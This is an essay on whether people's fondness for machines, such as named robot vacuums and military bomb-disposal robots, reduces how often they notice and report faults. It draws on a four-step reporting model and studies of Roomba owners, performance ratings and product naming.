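# Affection for machines as a bias in human oversight and fault reporting

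## What a fault report depends on

People grow fond of machines. Owners name their robot vacuums, soldiers mourn bomb-disposal robots, and some users of AI chatbots treat them as friends. These people are often the only ones who see a machine fail, so manufacturers, regulators and AI developers learn of many faults only if a user reports them. If fondness makes people slower to notice a fault, blame the machine for it or report it, then faults in the machines people like most will be underreported.

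Suppose two neighbours buy the same model of robot vacuum, and both units have a defective stair sensor that fails about once a month, causing the vacuum to fall. After the second fall, one neighbour writes to the manufacturer. The other, who has given the vacuum a name, as many owners do, puts a shoebox at the top of the stairs and thinks no more about it. The manufacturer now has only one complaint, although both machines are defective. Neither neighbour lied, and the second would probably have described the falls freely if asked, but an engineer reading the files cannot tell that household from one where the vacuum works.

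The name may explain why the second neighbour said nothing, but that neighbour may also be busier or more patient, or have carpet on the stairs. Telling these explanations apart requires distinguishing between words that people often use interchangeably.

### Fondness, trust and reliance

Affection, or attachment, is warm feeling toward a particular machine. People show it by naming the machine, worrying about it or not wanting a replacement. An owner who would happily swap a vacuum for an identical new one likes the model but is not attached to that particular vacuum. Liking is a weaker favourable feeling, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Most laboratory experiments can be expected to produce only liking, since a participant who meets a robot for half an hour has little time to become attached.

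Researchers do not use "attachment" consistently. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) finds that studies of people and robots have no agreed criteria for attachment. It cites a review by Mitchell and Jeon, who concluded that the usual questionnaires measure things that accompany attachment but not attachment itself. It also cites Law and colleagues, who would reserve the word for relationships that show the four behaviours social psychologists use to identify attachment between people. Few vacuum owners would meet that standard, so a looser definition from consumer research fits the present question better. *Product Attachment*, a doctoral study of household goods, defines attachment as the strength of a person's emotional bond with a specific product. *Product attachment and satisfaction* treats that bond as separate from satisfaction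 with how the product performs. The distinction matters because if fondness were only satisfaction, satisfaction would be enough to explain why fond users complain less.

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something non-human. *On seeing human* (2007) traces it to how readily a person's knowledge of other people comes to mind, the wish to explain and predict what a thing will do, and the wish for company. Anthropomorphism often accompanies affection, but the two are different. Someone who accuses a printer of spite is anthropomorphising it but feels no warmth towards it, and a violinist can love a violin without thinking it has intentions.

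Trust is the belief or attitude that a machine will do its job when someone depends on it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work builds on, distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output or leaving it unchecked. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Affection differs from both, since many people love an old car that they would never take on a motorway.

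Human oversight means people watching a machine's behaviour with the power to correct it, stop it or report it. It can fail for reasons unrelated to affection. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew need not have been fond of the system for this to happen. Checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants is called automation complacency, and it can occur even with machines people feel no affection for, such as a thermostat.

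Trust makes the effect of affection hard to isolate. People who trust an automated system tend to follow its advice more and watch it less, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, their review of how researchers measure trust. A machine that has worked well for a year may have earned both its owner's trust and affection. If the owner then misses a fault, trust alone might explain it. To attribute the missed fault to affection, a study has to compare people who trust the machine equally but differ in their affection for it.

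### Four steps from fault to record

A fault occurs when the machine does something it should not, or fails to do something it should. A fault report is any message about a fault that reaches someone able to act on it, whether a formal incident report or a thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer. Four steps lie between a fault and a report, and the fault in the neighbour's vacuum could have gone unreported because of a failure at any of them.

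An owner has to notice a fault before reporting it. If a robot vacuum falls down the stairs while the house is empty, whoever finds it at the bottom may think a child carried it down.

The owner then has to blame the machine rather than themselves. An owner who says "I left the landing dark" is taking the blame for a sensor failure. Research on shoppers suggests that this step matters. *Attributional Influences on Consumers' Desires To Communicate About Products* describes three studies in which the wish to complain to a firm depended on whether the buyer or the seller seemed responsible. In an experiment with 366 consumers, *Effects of product failure severity and locus of causality* found that people judged a brand most harshly when it had caused a failure and least harshly when they had caused it themselves, although this leniency shrank when the outcome was severe. *Online service failure,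 consumer attributions and expectations* found that customers blamed themselves more for a failed service when they had bought it online.

Next, the owner has to judge the fault worth reporting. A person's reporting threshold is how bad a problem must seem before they call it a fault or report it. Signal detection theory makes this idea precise by separating how well people can spot a fault from how readily they call something one. For example, an owner may ignore a machine's tumble onto carpet but report its tumble onto a sleeping cat.

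Finally, the owner has to tell someone. They may decide not to if the form is long, or if they suspect that the company will take the vacuum away and send a different one.

Criminologists and epidemiologists both break reporting into steps. *A model of crime victim decision making* divides the decision to call the police into labelling the event a crime, judging how serious it is, and choosing what to do about it. According to the 2011 edition of *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, a case of food poisoning is reported only if the sick person seeks medical care, someone sends a specimen to a laboratory, the laboratory tests for the right germ and finds it, and someone passes the result to the health authorities. *Relevance of social and structural determinants of health*, a narrative review of food safety in the United States, estimates that people seek care for 22 per cent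 of illnesses and that under 5 per cent of illnesses yield a specimen.

Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in an update under the same title, estimate the total number of illnesses by scaling up laboratory-confirmed cases with a multiplier for each germ. For *Salmonella* the multiplier is about 39, meaning that each confirmed infection represents about 39 illnesses. For *Campylobacter* it is 52.8. For invasive *Listeria* infection, which is so severe that the researchers assume 90 per cent of patients seek care, it is only 1.7. Comparing *Campylobacter* with *Listeria* by confirmed cases alone would therefore understate the ratio between them by a factor of about thirty. Comparing two machines by the number of complaints carries the same risk.

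For machines, the corresponding formula is:

**expected reports = faults × P(notice) × P(blame the machine, given noticed) × P(judge worth reporting) × P(tell)**

P stands for probability, and each probability applies only to faults that passed the earlier steps. P(tell), for instance, is the share of faults that people report out of those they have noticed, blamed on the machine and judged worth reporting. The formula leaves out complaints about things that were not faults.

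In this invented example, one group of users is neutral toward its machines and another is fond of them, and each group's machines produce 1,000 faults of the same kind.

| Step | Neutral users: share that passes | Faults left | Fond users: share that passes | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.80 | 800 | 0.70 | 700 |
| Blame the machine | 0.90 | 720 | 0.80 | 560 |
| Judge worth reporting | 0.50 | 360 | 0.35 | 196 |
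| Tell | 0.40 | 144 | 0.30 | about 59 |

The neutral users send 144 reports and the fond users about 59. An analyst who uses the number of reports to measure faults will conclude that the fond users' machines are about 2.4 times as reliable, even though both sets are equally reliable.

The differences at each step in the example are modest. Fond users fall short of neutral ones by about 12 per cent at noticing, 11 per cent at blaming, 30 per cent at judging and 25 per cent at telling, but these shortfalls multiply into a large gap in reports. Most experiments look at one step at a time and could miss this. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.8 against 0.7, at the usual standard of statistical significance, an experiment that shows each participant one fault needs nearly 300 people in each group. Smaller studies could find "no effect" at every step even when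 the combined effect was large. Fixing one step would also not close the gap. If an easier form raised the fond users' P(tell) to the neutral level of 0.4, they would send about 78 reports, still not much more than half as many as the neutral users.

Fondness does not have to lower the numbers in the formula. An owner who worries about a machine may watch it more closely and be more eager to get it repaired. If fond users keep the same figures for blaming and judging, but notice 0.9 of the faults and report 0.6 of those that reach the last step, they send about 151 reports, slightly more than the neutral group. So a finding that fond users are more forgiving does not by itself show that they report less, because the number of reports also depends on the other steps.

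### What would count as bias

Fondness biases fault reporting if it makes the same fault, in the same machine used in the same way, less likely to be recorded. This can happen even when the user acts reasonably. The second neighbour's shoebox is a good solution for a vacuum that falls downstairs, but it does harm if the manufacturer never learns about the fault.

In an ideal experiment, researchers would give many people identical machines with identical planted faults, make a randomly chosen half of the people fond of their machines, and count the fault reports. Researchers can't create fondness on demand, so they use substitutes such as giving the machine a name, a face or a friendly voice. These may change other things too, since a robot that talks well can also seem more competent. Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly have to rely on the correlation that fonder users complain less,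 which has at least three explanations that don't involve bias.

One possible reason people report fewer faults in machines they are fond of is that they like machines that work. The owner of a robot vacuum that never falls downstairs has little to complain about and is likely to be pleased with it. In this case, good performance causes the fondness, and the low number of complaints accurately reflects how well the machine works.

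Reports can also mislead because disappointed users leave. *Consumer-Product Attachment* (Schifferstein and Zwartkruis-Pelgrim, 2008) starts from the observation that people keep products they feel attached to and easily dispose of others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people buy a vacuum, 100 of the units are defective, and 80 of the people with defective units return them without saying why. A survey a year later reaches the 120 remaining owners. Only 20 of them, or one in six, have a defective machine, although half of the original buyers did. The remaining owners are also fonder of the product as a group than the original buyers were, since most of those with reason to dislike it have gone. The survey would therefore mislead even if everyone answered honestly. Schifferstein and Zwartkruis-Pelgrim found that attachment was highest for products people had owned for less than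 a year or for more than twenty. They suggest that the main reason is enjoyment for new products and memories for old ones. That is plausible, but departures could also explain part of the attachment to old products, since few people keep a product they dislike for twenty years.

The remaining explanation is that fond users use the machine differently. An owner who picks up cables and socks before each run, or keeps the robot vacuum away from the stairs, will see fewer faults than a neighbour who switches it on and goes to work. A fond owner could also see more faults, if they run the machine every day and the indifferent owner runs it once a month. A fair comparison therefore has to measure faults per hour of similar use.

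In the formula, good machines and careful owners both reduce the number of faults, while departures change whose faults are counted. Bias lowers one or more of the four probabilities. A tally of complaints gives only the product of all these terms, so it cannot show which of them changed.

### Liking in the rating of people

Workplace psychologists have argued for decades over the same correlation in ratings of employees. Supervisors give higher ratings to subordinates they like. Lefkowitz's (2000) literature review, *The role of interpersonal affective regard in supervisory performance ratings*, found that liking was also associated with less accurate ratings, a stronger halo effect (the tendency for one good impression to colour judgements of everything else), and a reluctance to punish poor performance. This reluctance is roughly the closest workplace equivalent to leaving a machine's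 fault unreported. But Lefkowitz also complained that most researchers had simply assumed that liking was a source of bias. His model sorts the possible causal paths into valid influences, biases, and paths that could be either, depending on circumstances.

Sutton, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between rater liking and performance ratings*, pooled studies of this link and distinguished two explanations for it. The "rater bias" explanation is that liking distorts the rating, because the supervisor either takes in information selectively or deliberately shades the rating. The "true performance" explanation is that good work earns both the rating and the liking, or that some other quality, such as diligence, leads to the good work, the rating and the liking. Both explanations predict the same positive correlation, so pooling more studies makes the estimate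 of that correlation more precise but doesn't show which explanation is right.

Evidence that ratings track performance poorly does not settle whether liking affects them either. *Effects of Ratee Task Performance and Interpersonal factors* (1995) used scores for several hundred US Army soldiers and found that ability, job knowledge and technical proficiency accounted for 13 per cent of the variance in supervisors' ratings and 7 per cent in peers' ratings. *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings* cites an analysis by Scullen and colleagues in which managers' actual performance accounted for only 20 to 25 per cent of the variability. Liking could explain much of the remainder, but the remainder also includes random error, differences between strict and lenient raters, and anything about good work that the tests failed to capture.

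Varying liking and performance separately helps show whether liking biases a judgement. Bauch, Kotzian and Weißenberger (2020), in *Likeability in subjective performance evaluations*, asked 241 German students to play a regional manager and rate a store manager called Michael Schmitz from 0 to 10. Some first read that Schmitz was considerate and unassuming, others that he was boastful and gossipy, and a control group read nothing about his character. All of them saw a report with four performance measures. Three were always average, and the fourth was poor, average or good. When the fourth was poor, students who had read the pleasant description gave Schmitz an average of 4.69, and those who had read no description gave him 3.64. The pleasant description raised the rating by about one point for the same performance, which is bias by the test above.

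Liking may soften the effect of bad news in particular. A poor performance measure instead of an average one lowered the rating by 1.32 points for the Schmitz without a description, but by only 0.47 for the likeable Schmitz. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence that liking raises ratings in general. Comparisons that Bauch and colleagues designed around their prediction supported it, but the standard test for an interaction between liking and performance was not significant. The students also had the poor figure printed in front of them, so the experiment provides good evidence about how people weigh a failure but none about whether they would have noticed it unprompted.

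The same experiment also supports the rival reading. Students afterwards rated how much they had liked Schmitz on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.17 when the fourth measure was poor, 3.49 when it was average and 3.73 when it was good. Changing one line in a fictional man's performance report slightly changed how much students liked him. Bias and true performance both had an effect in this twenty-minute exercise, and someone who saw only the final ratings and the liking scores could not have told how much each contributed.

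Liking does not always distort judgement. *The effect of affect in performance appraisal* reports three earlier experiments in which raters read sketches of teachers that varied likeableness separately from performance. In the first, with 288 raters, likeableness affected the accuracy of ratings only in combination with the teacher's performance and the rater's sex. In the second, liking and performance interacted only when raters saw the rating form after reading about the teacher. Raters who saw the form beforehand were more accurate. One result of this kind is limited evidence, but it gives some reason to suspect that liking sways people less when they know in advance what they will have to judge.

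An owner's feeling for a vacuum may differ from a manager's feeling for a human subordinate. *Search Dog Handlers Show Positive Bias When Scoring Their Own Dog's Performance* offers a parallel that doesn't involve human subordinates. Handlers scored their own dogs too favourably, some much more than others, and the study names the level of attachment between handler and dog as one possible influence. Affection isn't the only possible explanation, because a low score for a dog also reflects badly on its handler.

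## Roomba owners, bomb-disposal crews and the faults of robots they were fond of

Sung, Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 owners of the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum made by the American company iRobot, for *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007). Twenty-seven of the 30 households had changed their homes to suit the robot, often to work around something it did badly. The interviews describe in detail how people can deal with a robot's failures without complaining to anyone, but they are much weaker evidence that people do this out of fondness.

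### The owners and the work they did

To study how people form close relationships with household machines, the researchers looked for people who already felt close to one. They collected 760 messages from an online forum for Roomba owners, and 188 of them, about a quarter, described some kind of closeness to the robot. From these posts they picked out owners who had expressed strong ties to their Roombas without being asked, and they interviewed 30 of them, 18 by telephone and 12 by email. They asked which robots people owned, how often they ran them, whether they had given the robot a name, a gender or a personality, and what they saw as its advantages, its drawbacks and the improvements it needed.

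The 16 men and 14 women lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland and Austria, and most had college degrees. They had owned a Roomba for ten months on average. Twelve had more than one, and one person had nine, with two more on the way. Twenty-one had named their robot, 16 referred to it as male, and 18 felt it had intentions, feelings and characteristics of its own. Three listed it as a family member when the researchers asked who lived in the household. But a name was an imperfect sign of affection. One woman had never named hers because she thought "Roomba" already suited it, yet she called it her baby and could not imagine being without it.

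The owners described many small failures. Their robots got stuck under chairs, trapped themselves in bathrooms and caught their brushes in long rugs. When dust clogged the sensors, a robot would go in circles on one spot, which owners called the "Circle Dance".

Owners did a good deal of work to prevent all this. They lifted cables off the floor, moved furniture and raised chairs so the robot could pass underneath. One owner taped down the tassels of a carpet before every run. Another threw out a living-room rug that kept jamming the brushes, and someone else bought a new refrigerator that the Roomba could fit under. Most owners also opened and cleaned the robot nearly every time they used it, which took about 15 minutes and was the only extra task they complained about. When the researchers asked whether picking things up off the floor was a burden, some owners said it was the least they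 could do for a robot that worked so hard.

### How this work hides faults

An owner who lifts the cables before each run prevents the jam, so there is no fault to report and no bias in the reporting. But the manufacturer still does not learn that cables jam the brushes in an ordinary home. If every household that altered its home had completely prevented cable jams, and all owners were equally ready to complain about them, these 30 households would make 90 per cent fewer complaints about cable jams than if nobody had changed anything, although the robot would be no better.

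Rescuing a stuck robot is different because the owner has already seen the fault. Sung and colleagues noticed that owners often said they had worried about the robot or felt sorry for it, instead of complaining about the extra work. Some found it entertaining to watch the robot near obstacles. An owner who feels sorry for a stuck robot probably does not think of the failure as something to raise with the manufacturer.

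Some owners saw getting stuck on a particular piece of furniture, missing the same spot every time or bumping into the same wall as part of the robot's personality rather than as failures. A man with two Roombas described one as crazy, because it ran into things and went where it should not, and the other as refined, although he knew that they ran the same or similar software. An engineer might have wondered whether the crazy one had a bad sensor. Anthropomorphism seems to have raised the owner's threshold for reporting a fault, since he could explain the behaviour without assuming that anything was wrong.

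Maintenance may also shift blame from the machine to the owner. Owners who clean the sensors to prevent the Circle Dance may take a spinning robot as a sign that somebody skipped a cleaning. This is only a guess, since Sung and colleagues did not study blame, but it fits the research on shoppers who blame themselves for failures they had a part in.

The prospect of a repair gave some owners a reason not to report faults. People who had sent a robot away described it as dead, sick or in hospital, and were surprised at their own grief. One household had "real reservation" about exchanging a robot they called Spot, because they knew a different one would come back. They still exchanged it, so the company presumably heard what was wrong. Another owner, who had bought one of the first Roombas about five years earlier, said those early models did not last long because of technical problems. She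 kept buying replacements, so she would look like a satisfied customer in a sales record.

Other details in the interviews suggest the opposite. These owners followed their robots from room to room, put dust in front of them to see whether they picked it up, and ran them several times a day to check how much dirt they had collected. Watching a robot that closely should make a person more likely to notice a fault. The owners were also unusually talkative about their robots. All 30 had shown theirs to visitors, and one Finnish owner, worried about sales in Finland, made a video of her Roomba and sent it to the local distributor. She could have sent the distributor a list of defects too. The owners also wrote on a public forum, where a post about a broken brush would serve as a fault report if anyone at the company read it. These 30 people may well have reported more faults than the average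 owner, but the interviews contain no count that would settle this.

### Owners who were less devoted

Sung and colleagues chose people who were fond of their Roombas and described that fondness. This was reasonable for their purpose, and they warned that the results might not hold for all owners. But the interviews included no indifferent owners for comparison, and such owners may lift the cables too.

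The same team checked some of this in an online survey of 379 Roomba owners, a larger and more ordinary group (Sung, Grinter and colleagues, 2008, *Housewives or Technophiles?*). More than 90 per cent came through an advertisement on the San Francisco pages of Craigslist, a general classifieds site, and only a few through the fan forum. The table compares their answers with those of the forum enthusiasts.

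| | Forum enthusiasts, 2007 (30) | Survey respondents, 2008 (379) |
|---|---|---|
| Named the robot | 70% | 23% |
| Gave it a gender | 53% | 36% |
| Saw a personality in it | 60% | 12% |
| Changed the home to suit it | 90% | 48% |

Signs of affection and anthropomorphism were much rarer in the survey, but almost half of the respondents had still altered their homes. Only 87 people had named their robot, so at least 93 of the 180 who made changes did so for a robot without a name. About a tenth of all respondents had made changes before they first used a Roomba, when they could hardly have been attached to it. Changes were also more common among respondents with a technical education, job or hobby (55 per cent) than among the others (40 per cent). So people also compensate for a robot's weaknesses for practical reasons, and a manufacturer would lose information about those weaknesses even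 if nobody grew fond of a vacuum cleaner. The survey does not show whether fondness adds to this loss, because Sung and colleagues did not report whether people who named their robots were more likely to alter their homes.

The survey also contains some evidence that owners still judged their robots by results. On a satisfaction scale of 1 to 7, respondents who had named their robot averaged 4.99, and those who had not averaged 4.57. The gap was more than three times as large between people who rarely had to vacuum by hand after the robot, who averaged 5.13, and people who always had to, who averaged 3.63. Having to vacuum again is a rough measure of how well a robot cleans, since some people want cleaner floors than others.

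All of these people owned a Roomba at the time of the survey, and Sung and colleagues noted that researchers still needed to study owners who had given up on theirs. *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (Fink, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) describes some people who gave up. The researchers gave Roombas to nine Swiss households and followed them for six months with interviews and cleaning diaries. Only one person named the robot, calling it Elvis, and the researchers took this to be mostly for fun. By the end, three households had made the robot part of their routine, four used it now and then, and two had rejected it. Several had been unwilling to spend time learning how to use it well and had given up after some disappointment. A company that counts complaints would find it hard to tell these households from Sung's enthusiasts, because people who have stopped using a robot don't complain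 about it either.

A 71-year-old woman in the Swiss study, who lived with a dog and two tortoises, was disappointed with her Roomba but told the researchers, after some hesitation, that she felt attached to it. She talked to it, and at first she collected dust while it was running because she would have felt bad about not helping. Before a holiday she telephoned to ask whether she should lend it to a neighbour so that it would not lack attention. She still stopped using it after about three months, and it is hard to say how her attachment affected her willingness to criticise it. Fink and colleagues had tried to measure attachment in every household, but the two interviewers explained the word differently, so the ratings were unusable.

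Low expectations could explain some of the tolerance that looks like affection. A person who expects little of a robot vacuum will forgive a missed patch of dust without having to like the machine. Before seeing the robot, people in households that later adopted it rated their overall impression of it 4.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.7 in households that later rejected it. Only 15 people gave ratings, so the figures are shaky.

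*Robots in the Wild* also gave robots to 30 households that had never had one. This approach avoids recruiting fans, but it has a smaller drawback, because people who got the robot free and can talk to a researcher have less reason to write to the manufacturer. Such studies are therefore a poor place to look for ordinary complaints.

### A robot beside an ordinary vacuum

One way to separate a robot's charm from its performance is to compare it with a plain machine that cleans about as well. *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, an article from the US National Science Foundation, describes how the design researcher Jodi Forlizzi did this with six families in Pennsylvania. Forlizzi gave each family either a Roomba or a light stick vacuum with similar cleaning capacity, and for a year the families kept diaries, took photographs and checked in with the researchers.

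Neither machine cleaned especially well. The stick vacuum impressed nobody, and one user said it was for people who don't really clean much. Some Roomba users were unimpressed too, and a family in an older house full of fringed rugs decided that it was not meant for a home like theirs. The stick vacuum changed nobody's routine, but families with a Roomba kept clutter off the floor so that it could run, and some named it and talked to it. One woman called hers Manuel because it had a personality. Most kept using it despite their criticisms, and one elderly couple bought a second one for upstairs. Sung and colleagues, who cite Forlizzi's results, add that the Roomba was still in use after a year, while another vacuum had replaced the stick model.

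These families seem to have tolerated weaker cleaning from a robot than they would have accepted from a stick vacuum. Affection may be the reason, but a sensible person might also accept weaker cleaning from a Roomba because it cleans under the bed while its owner does something else. Forlizzi attributed the difference to the robot's autonomous and partly intelligent features, which could produce both the convenience and the fondness. Six families are too few to separate the two effects. The family with the fringed rugs did state the robot's weakness clearly when someone asked.

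### What a name does to a stapler

In the survey, owners who had named their Roombas were slightly more satisfied with them, but Sung and colleagues could not say whether the naming led to the satisfaction or the other way round. In three experiments in *The Name Game*, Stoner, Loken and Stadler Blank (2018) told some people to name a product and others not to, which can show whether naming leads to satisfaction.

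In the first experiment, 48 American students each received a plain yellow stress ball and instructions to squeeze it at least once a day. A randomly chosen group also had to name the ball and explain the name. Four weeks later, the researchers asked the 40 students who came back how much money they would want for the ball. Those who had named it asked for $4.07 on average, and the others asked for $2.67. The difference was statistically significant, but the estimate of its size is rough because only 40 students took part in this final step.

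In the second experiment, 200 students saw pictures of a blue stapler. Some made up a name for it, some read that it was called "Blue" or "Steve", and the rest saw no name. All rated how likely they would be to buy it on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who made up a name gave an average rating of 4.49, and those who saw no name gave 3.50. The two groups that read a name gave averages of 3.75 and 3.74, which were not significantly higher than the average for no name.

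The students also rated how much they felt the stapler was theirs, a feeling psychologists call psychological ownership. Ratings of ownership were highest among those who had chosen a name, at 2.80 out of 7, compared with 1.79 among those who saw no name. Stoner and colleagues argue that this feeling explains the higher ratings of the stapler. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect of naming, because the researchers assigned naming at random but only measured ownership.

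A third experiment asked 121 online workers to rate a mug or a stapler under a name they made up, a descriptive name such as "Muggy", and an unrelated name such as "Bob". Their attitudes toward the object averaged 5.34 with the name they made up, 4.26 with the descriptive one and 3.36 with the unrelated one. People tended to rate the object higher when they thought its name was creative and fitting. Each participant rated all three versions, so some may have guessed the purpose of the study, and the experiment did not include an unnamed version.

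Choosing a name can make a person value a thing more, even a stapler on a screen. This makes it plausible that some of the extra satisfaction among Roomba owners who named their robots came from the naming, although people who name a robot unprompted may differ from students who do it on instruction. The stress-ball result also bears on the last reporting step. If reporting a fault means having the robot replaced, anything that makes people want more money to part with it gives them a reason not to report the fault.

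However, none of these products went wrong, and a stress ball hardly can, so participants had no faults to overlook or complain about. Stoner and colleagues suggest that future research look at products that perform poorly, where the effect might disappear or even backfire. A backfire is easy to imagine, since a person who has named a vacuum and begun to think of it as theirs may take its failures harder. A naming experiment with defective robots could test this.

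### What bomb-disposal crews said about their robots

Bomb-disposal crews can't be as indulgent of their robots' faults as Roomba owners, for whom a bad run usually just leaves some dust. For *The Quiet Professional*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the remote-controlled robots they used to inspect, move and take apart explosives.

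The group was made up of 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49, with an average of 13 years of service. Fifteen served in the Army, five in the Air Force, two in the Navy and one in the Marine Corps. Carpenter found most of them by asking participants to suggest others. In semi-structured interviews of about 40 minutes each, Carpenter asked 12 prepared questions and followed up on whatever seemed interesting. Nine interviews were in person and 14 were over the internet. A second researcher helped sort the answers into themes. Carpenter asked operators how they felt about the robot they had worked with the longest, but none of the 12 questions was about how crews reported malfunctions, so what the operators said about faults came up while they were talking about other things.

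When Carpenter asked them to define a robot, all 23 called it a tool, a device, a machine or something mechanical. Many then described it in other ways. An Army sergeant identified as Brady called his robot Elly and coaxed her with "C'mon honey" as she pulled a bomb apart. Wade, another soldier, said he took care of his robot, Fido, as well as he did his team members. Connor's team slept in their truck with their robot in the centre aisle, and the youngest named it Danielle, as a joke about having a woman to cuddle with at night. Names are a poor measure of affection here, as they were among the Roomba owners, because some operators named robots out of boredom or loneliness, or to keep up morale.

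The operators readily described faults. Aaron, a soldier of 31, said that if his crew felt anything towards the robot, "it would be anger and frustration". It often lost its radio link, and sometimes it drove off towards a bomb and suddenly started spinning in circles for no reason he could find. This sounds like the Roomba's Circle Dance, but the operators didn't give it a friendly name. Sarah called the robots finicky because the picture could vanish for two or three seconds and leave the operator disoriented. Mino, who served in the Air Force, had little confidence in one robot because its batteries died or it swerved out of control and hit a wall. In several cases crews fixed a shortcoming on the spot, for example by taping a tool to the robot's claw.

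On a quick reading, the harshest complaints come from people who expressed no affection, and the warmest words from people such as Brady who had few complaints. One would expect this pattern if fondness silenced criticism, but also if crews grew fond of robots that worked and disliked robots that spun in circles, which is the "true performance" explanation from the research on supervisors. The quotations are not enough to tell which explanation is right, especially as Carpenter chose them to illustrate themes rather than to compare fond operators with indifferent ones.

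Some operators were fond of their robots but also critical of them. Jeremy, an Army team leader, said that he liked robots a lot and that they had saved many lives. When Carpenter asked whether he disliked anything about them, he answered that "you always have problems with them" and listed lost connections, robots that got stuck, and explosive lines that became tangled round the robot so that someone had to walk out and free it. When Carpenter later let him check the transcript, he left these faults in but asked to soften the sentence to say that one *can* have problems with robots, rather than that one always does. He may just have wanted the record to be accurate, since "always" was probably an exaggeration, though affection could also have played a part.

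Jed, a Navy senior chief, is the clearest example of someone who both grew fond of robots and reported their faults. He said that operators definitely build an affection for a machine that has done work that could have killed them. He had also served on a military committee that reviewed equipment, where he pressed for better ground robots. He even wanted a full human avatar. One man's case proves little about other users, but it shows that someone who is fond of a machine can criticise it energetically when an organisation makes that his job.

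### Funerals and replacements

The best-known stories about military robots describe soldiers mourning them. Ben, in the Air Force, told Carpenter that a bomb had blown apart a friend's robot. The crew brought back what Ben called the carcass, and the next day a sign on the base had the operator's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" Jed described a rush of feelings after losing a robot, which he called a "poor little fella." He was angry that somebody had destroyed it, uneasy that he was now one step closer to having to get out of the truck himself, a little melancholy, and on the whole glad that it had been the robot and not the crew.

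Armstrong's article for the university's news office, *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, quotes Carpenter as saying that some operators described holding a funeral for a robot. University of Washington Magazine reprints an anonymous Reddit comment saying that soldiers at Taji gave a destroyed robot two medals and a burial with a 21-gun salute, and that some people were upset about it. This story is second-hand at best, and the magazine adds to the doubt by placing Taji, which is in Iraq, in Tajikistan.

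Even if all such stories are true, they are weak evidence about fault reporting, because nobody can overlook a robot destroyed by a bomb, and a funeral makes the loss public. It is less certain that crews report small faults, such as a loose control or a camera that cuts out now and then. The stories are also partly jokes. Ben said that the sense of loss was nowhere near what he would feel for a wounded friend, and that kidding around inevitably followed.

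Brady said that each robot had its quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and that an operator got to know them. If he lost a robot after four months, he would "have to learn a whole new robot". He did not expect to miss the old one much, since there were spares. An operator therefore has a practical reason to keep a slightly faulty machine, because a familiar fault may be safer than an unfamiliar robot. The household with Spot was also reluctant to exchange its robot, but for sentimental reasons. If both kept quiet about a minor defect, an observer could not tell the two motives apart from their silence alone.

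Once an operator has learned a robot's quirk, it no longer looks like a fault, just as a Roomba's tendency to hit one wall came to be seen as part of its personality. The operator compensates for it without thinking, and the next person to use the robot discovers it only when it causes trouble. Carpenter's interviews contain no evidence that this caused an accident.

### Did attachment affect their work?

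Armstrong reports that operators told Carpenter that their attachment to the robots did not affect their performance, and that the chance of losing a robot did not affect whether they sent it into danger. Carpenter's dissertation supports this. Rashad, an Army staff sergeant, said that crews use robots because the robots are expendable. Brady first answered "yes and no" when Carpenter asked whether danger to the robot had ever affected his decisions, but his concern was the trouble of learning a new machine. He would send a robot rather than a person.

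In the news article, Carpenter said, "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making", and worried that an operator might hesitate to use a robot that had become more than a tool. Carpenter worried most about future robots that look more like people or animals. The dissertation was more cautious. In it, Carpenter wrote that the interviews gave less information about whether people's social behaviour towards robots strongly influenced their decisions or the outcome of missions.

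The operators may be right, but their own accounts cannot prove it. Brady knows what he decided about Elly, but not what he would have decided that day about a robot he had never used, and the effect of attachment is the difference between those two decisions. People are often poor judges of such influences on themselves. The operators also had reason to answer as they did. They took great pride in analysing risks calmly, and admitting that they had hesitated over a robot would have meant admitting that they had put a teammate in danger. Their accounts are even less useful for missed faults, because an operator who overlooked a weak battery out of affection would have no memory of it to report to Carpenter.

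None of this is evidence that the operators were wrong. Carpenter's statement that attachment will affect decisions is a general belief about people, and no interview in the study describes a mission that went badly because someone wanted to spare a robot. The worry is also about reluctance to put a robot at risk, which is different from failing to report its faults. An operator who hesitates to send a robot towards a bomb may be the first to notice that its left track is slipping.

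Operators' identification with their robots may affect fault reporting more than affection does. Several described the robot as an extension of themselves, and David, an Army sergeant, said it was "just an extension of my hands". Some claimed they could tell who was driving a robot by the way it moved. According to Armstrong, mechanical problems frustrated some operators, who felt the problems reflected badly on them. University of Washington Magazine reports Carpenter's view that an operator can feel responsible when the robot fails. Simon, an experienced Marine, said that if the operator isn't any good, the robot isn't either. An operator who thinks this way may blame a failure on clumsy driving and never report a fault in the machine. As with the dog handlers, this could happen without any affection.

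### When a fault can kill

The two settings differ most in the consequences of a fault. A faulty Roomba may leave a corner dirty, but when a bomb-disposal robot fails, somebody usually has to put on a protective suit and walk up to the bomb. According to the magazine, that person is normally the team leader and not the operator, so an operator who ignores a fault is risking a colleague's life. Wade knew that if something happened to Fido, "it was your turn", so he kept the robot clean and its batteries charged.

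Such stakes should work against any bias, because they give crews a strong reason to notice faults. Looking after the machine also helps, since a person who cleans sand out of a robot every day will see a worn part early. Jed said that when a team came back from a mission, everyone met to discuss what had happened and what they could have done differently. Faults that nobody would have bothered to write down can come up in that kind of discussion. Roomba owners have nothing similar unless they belong to a forum.

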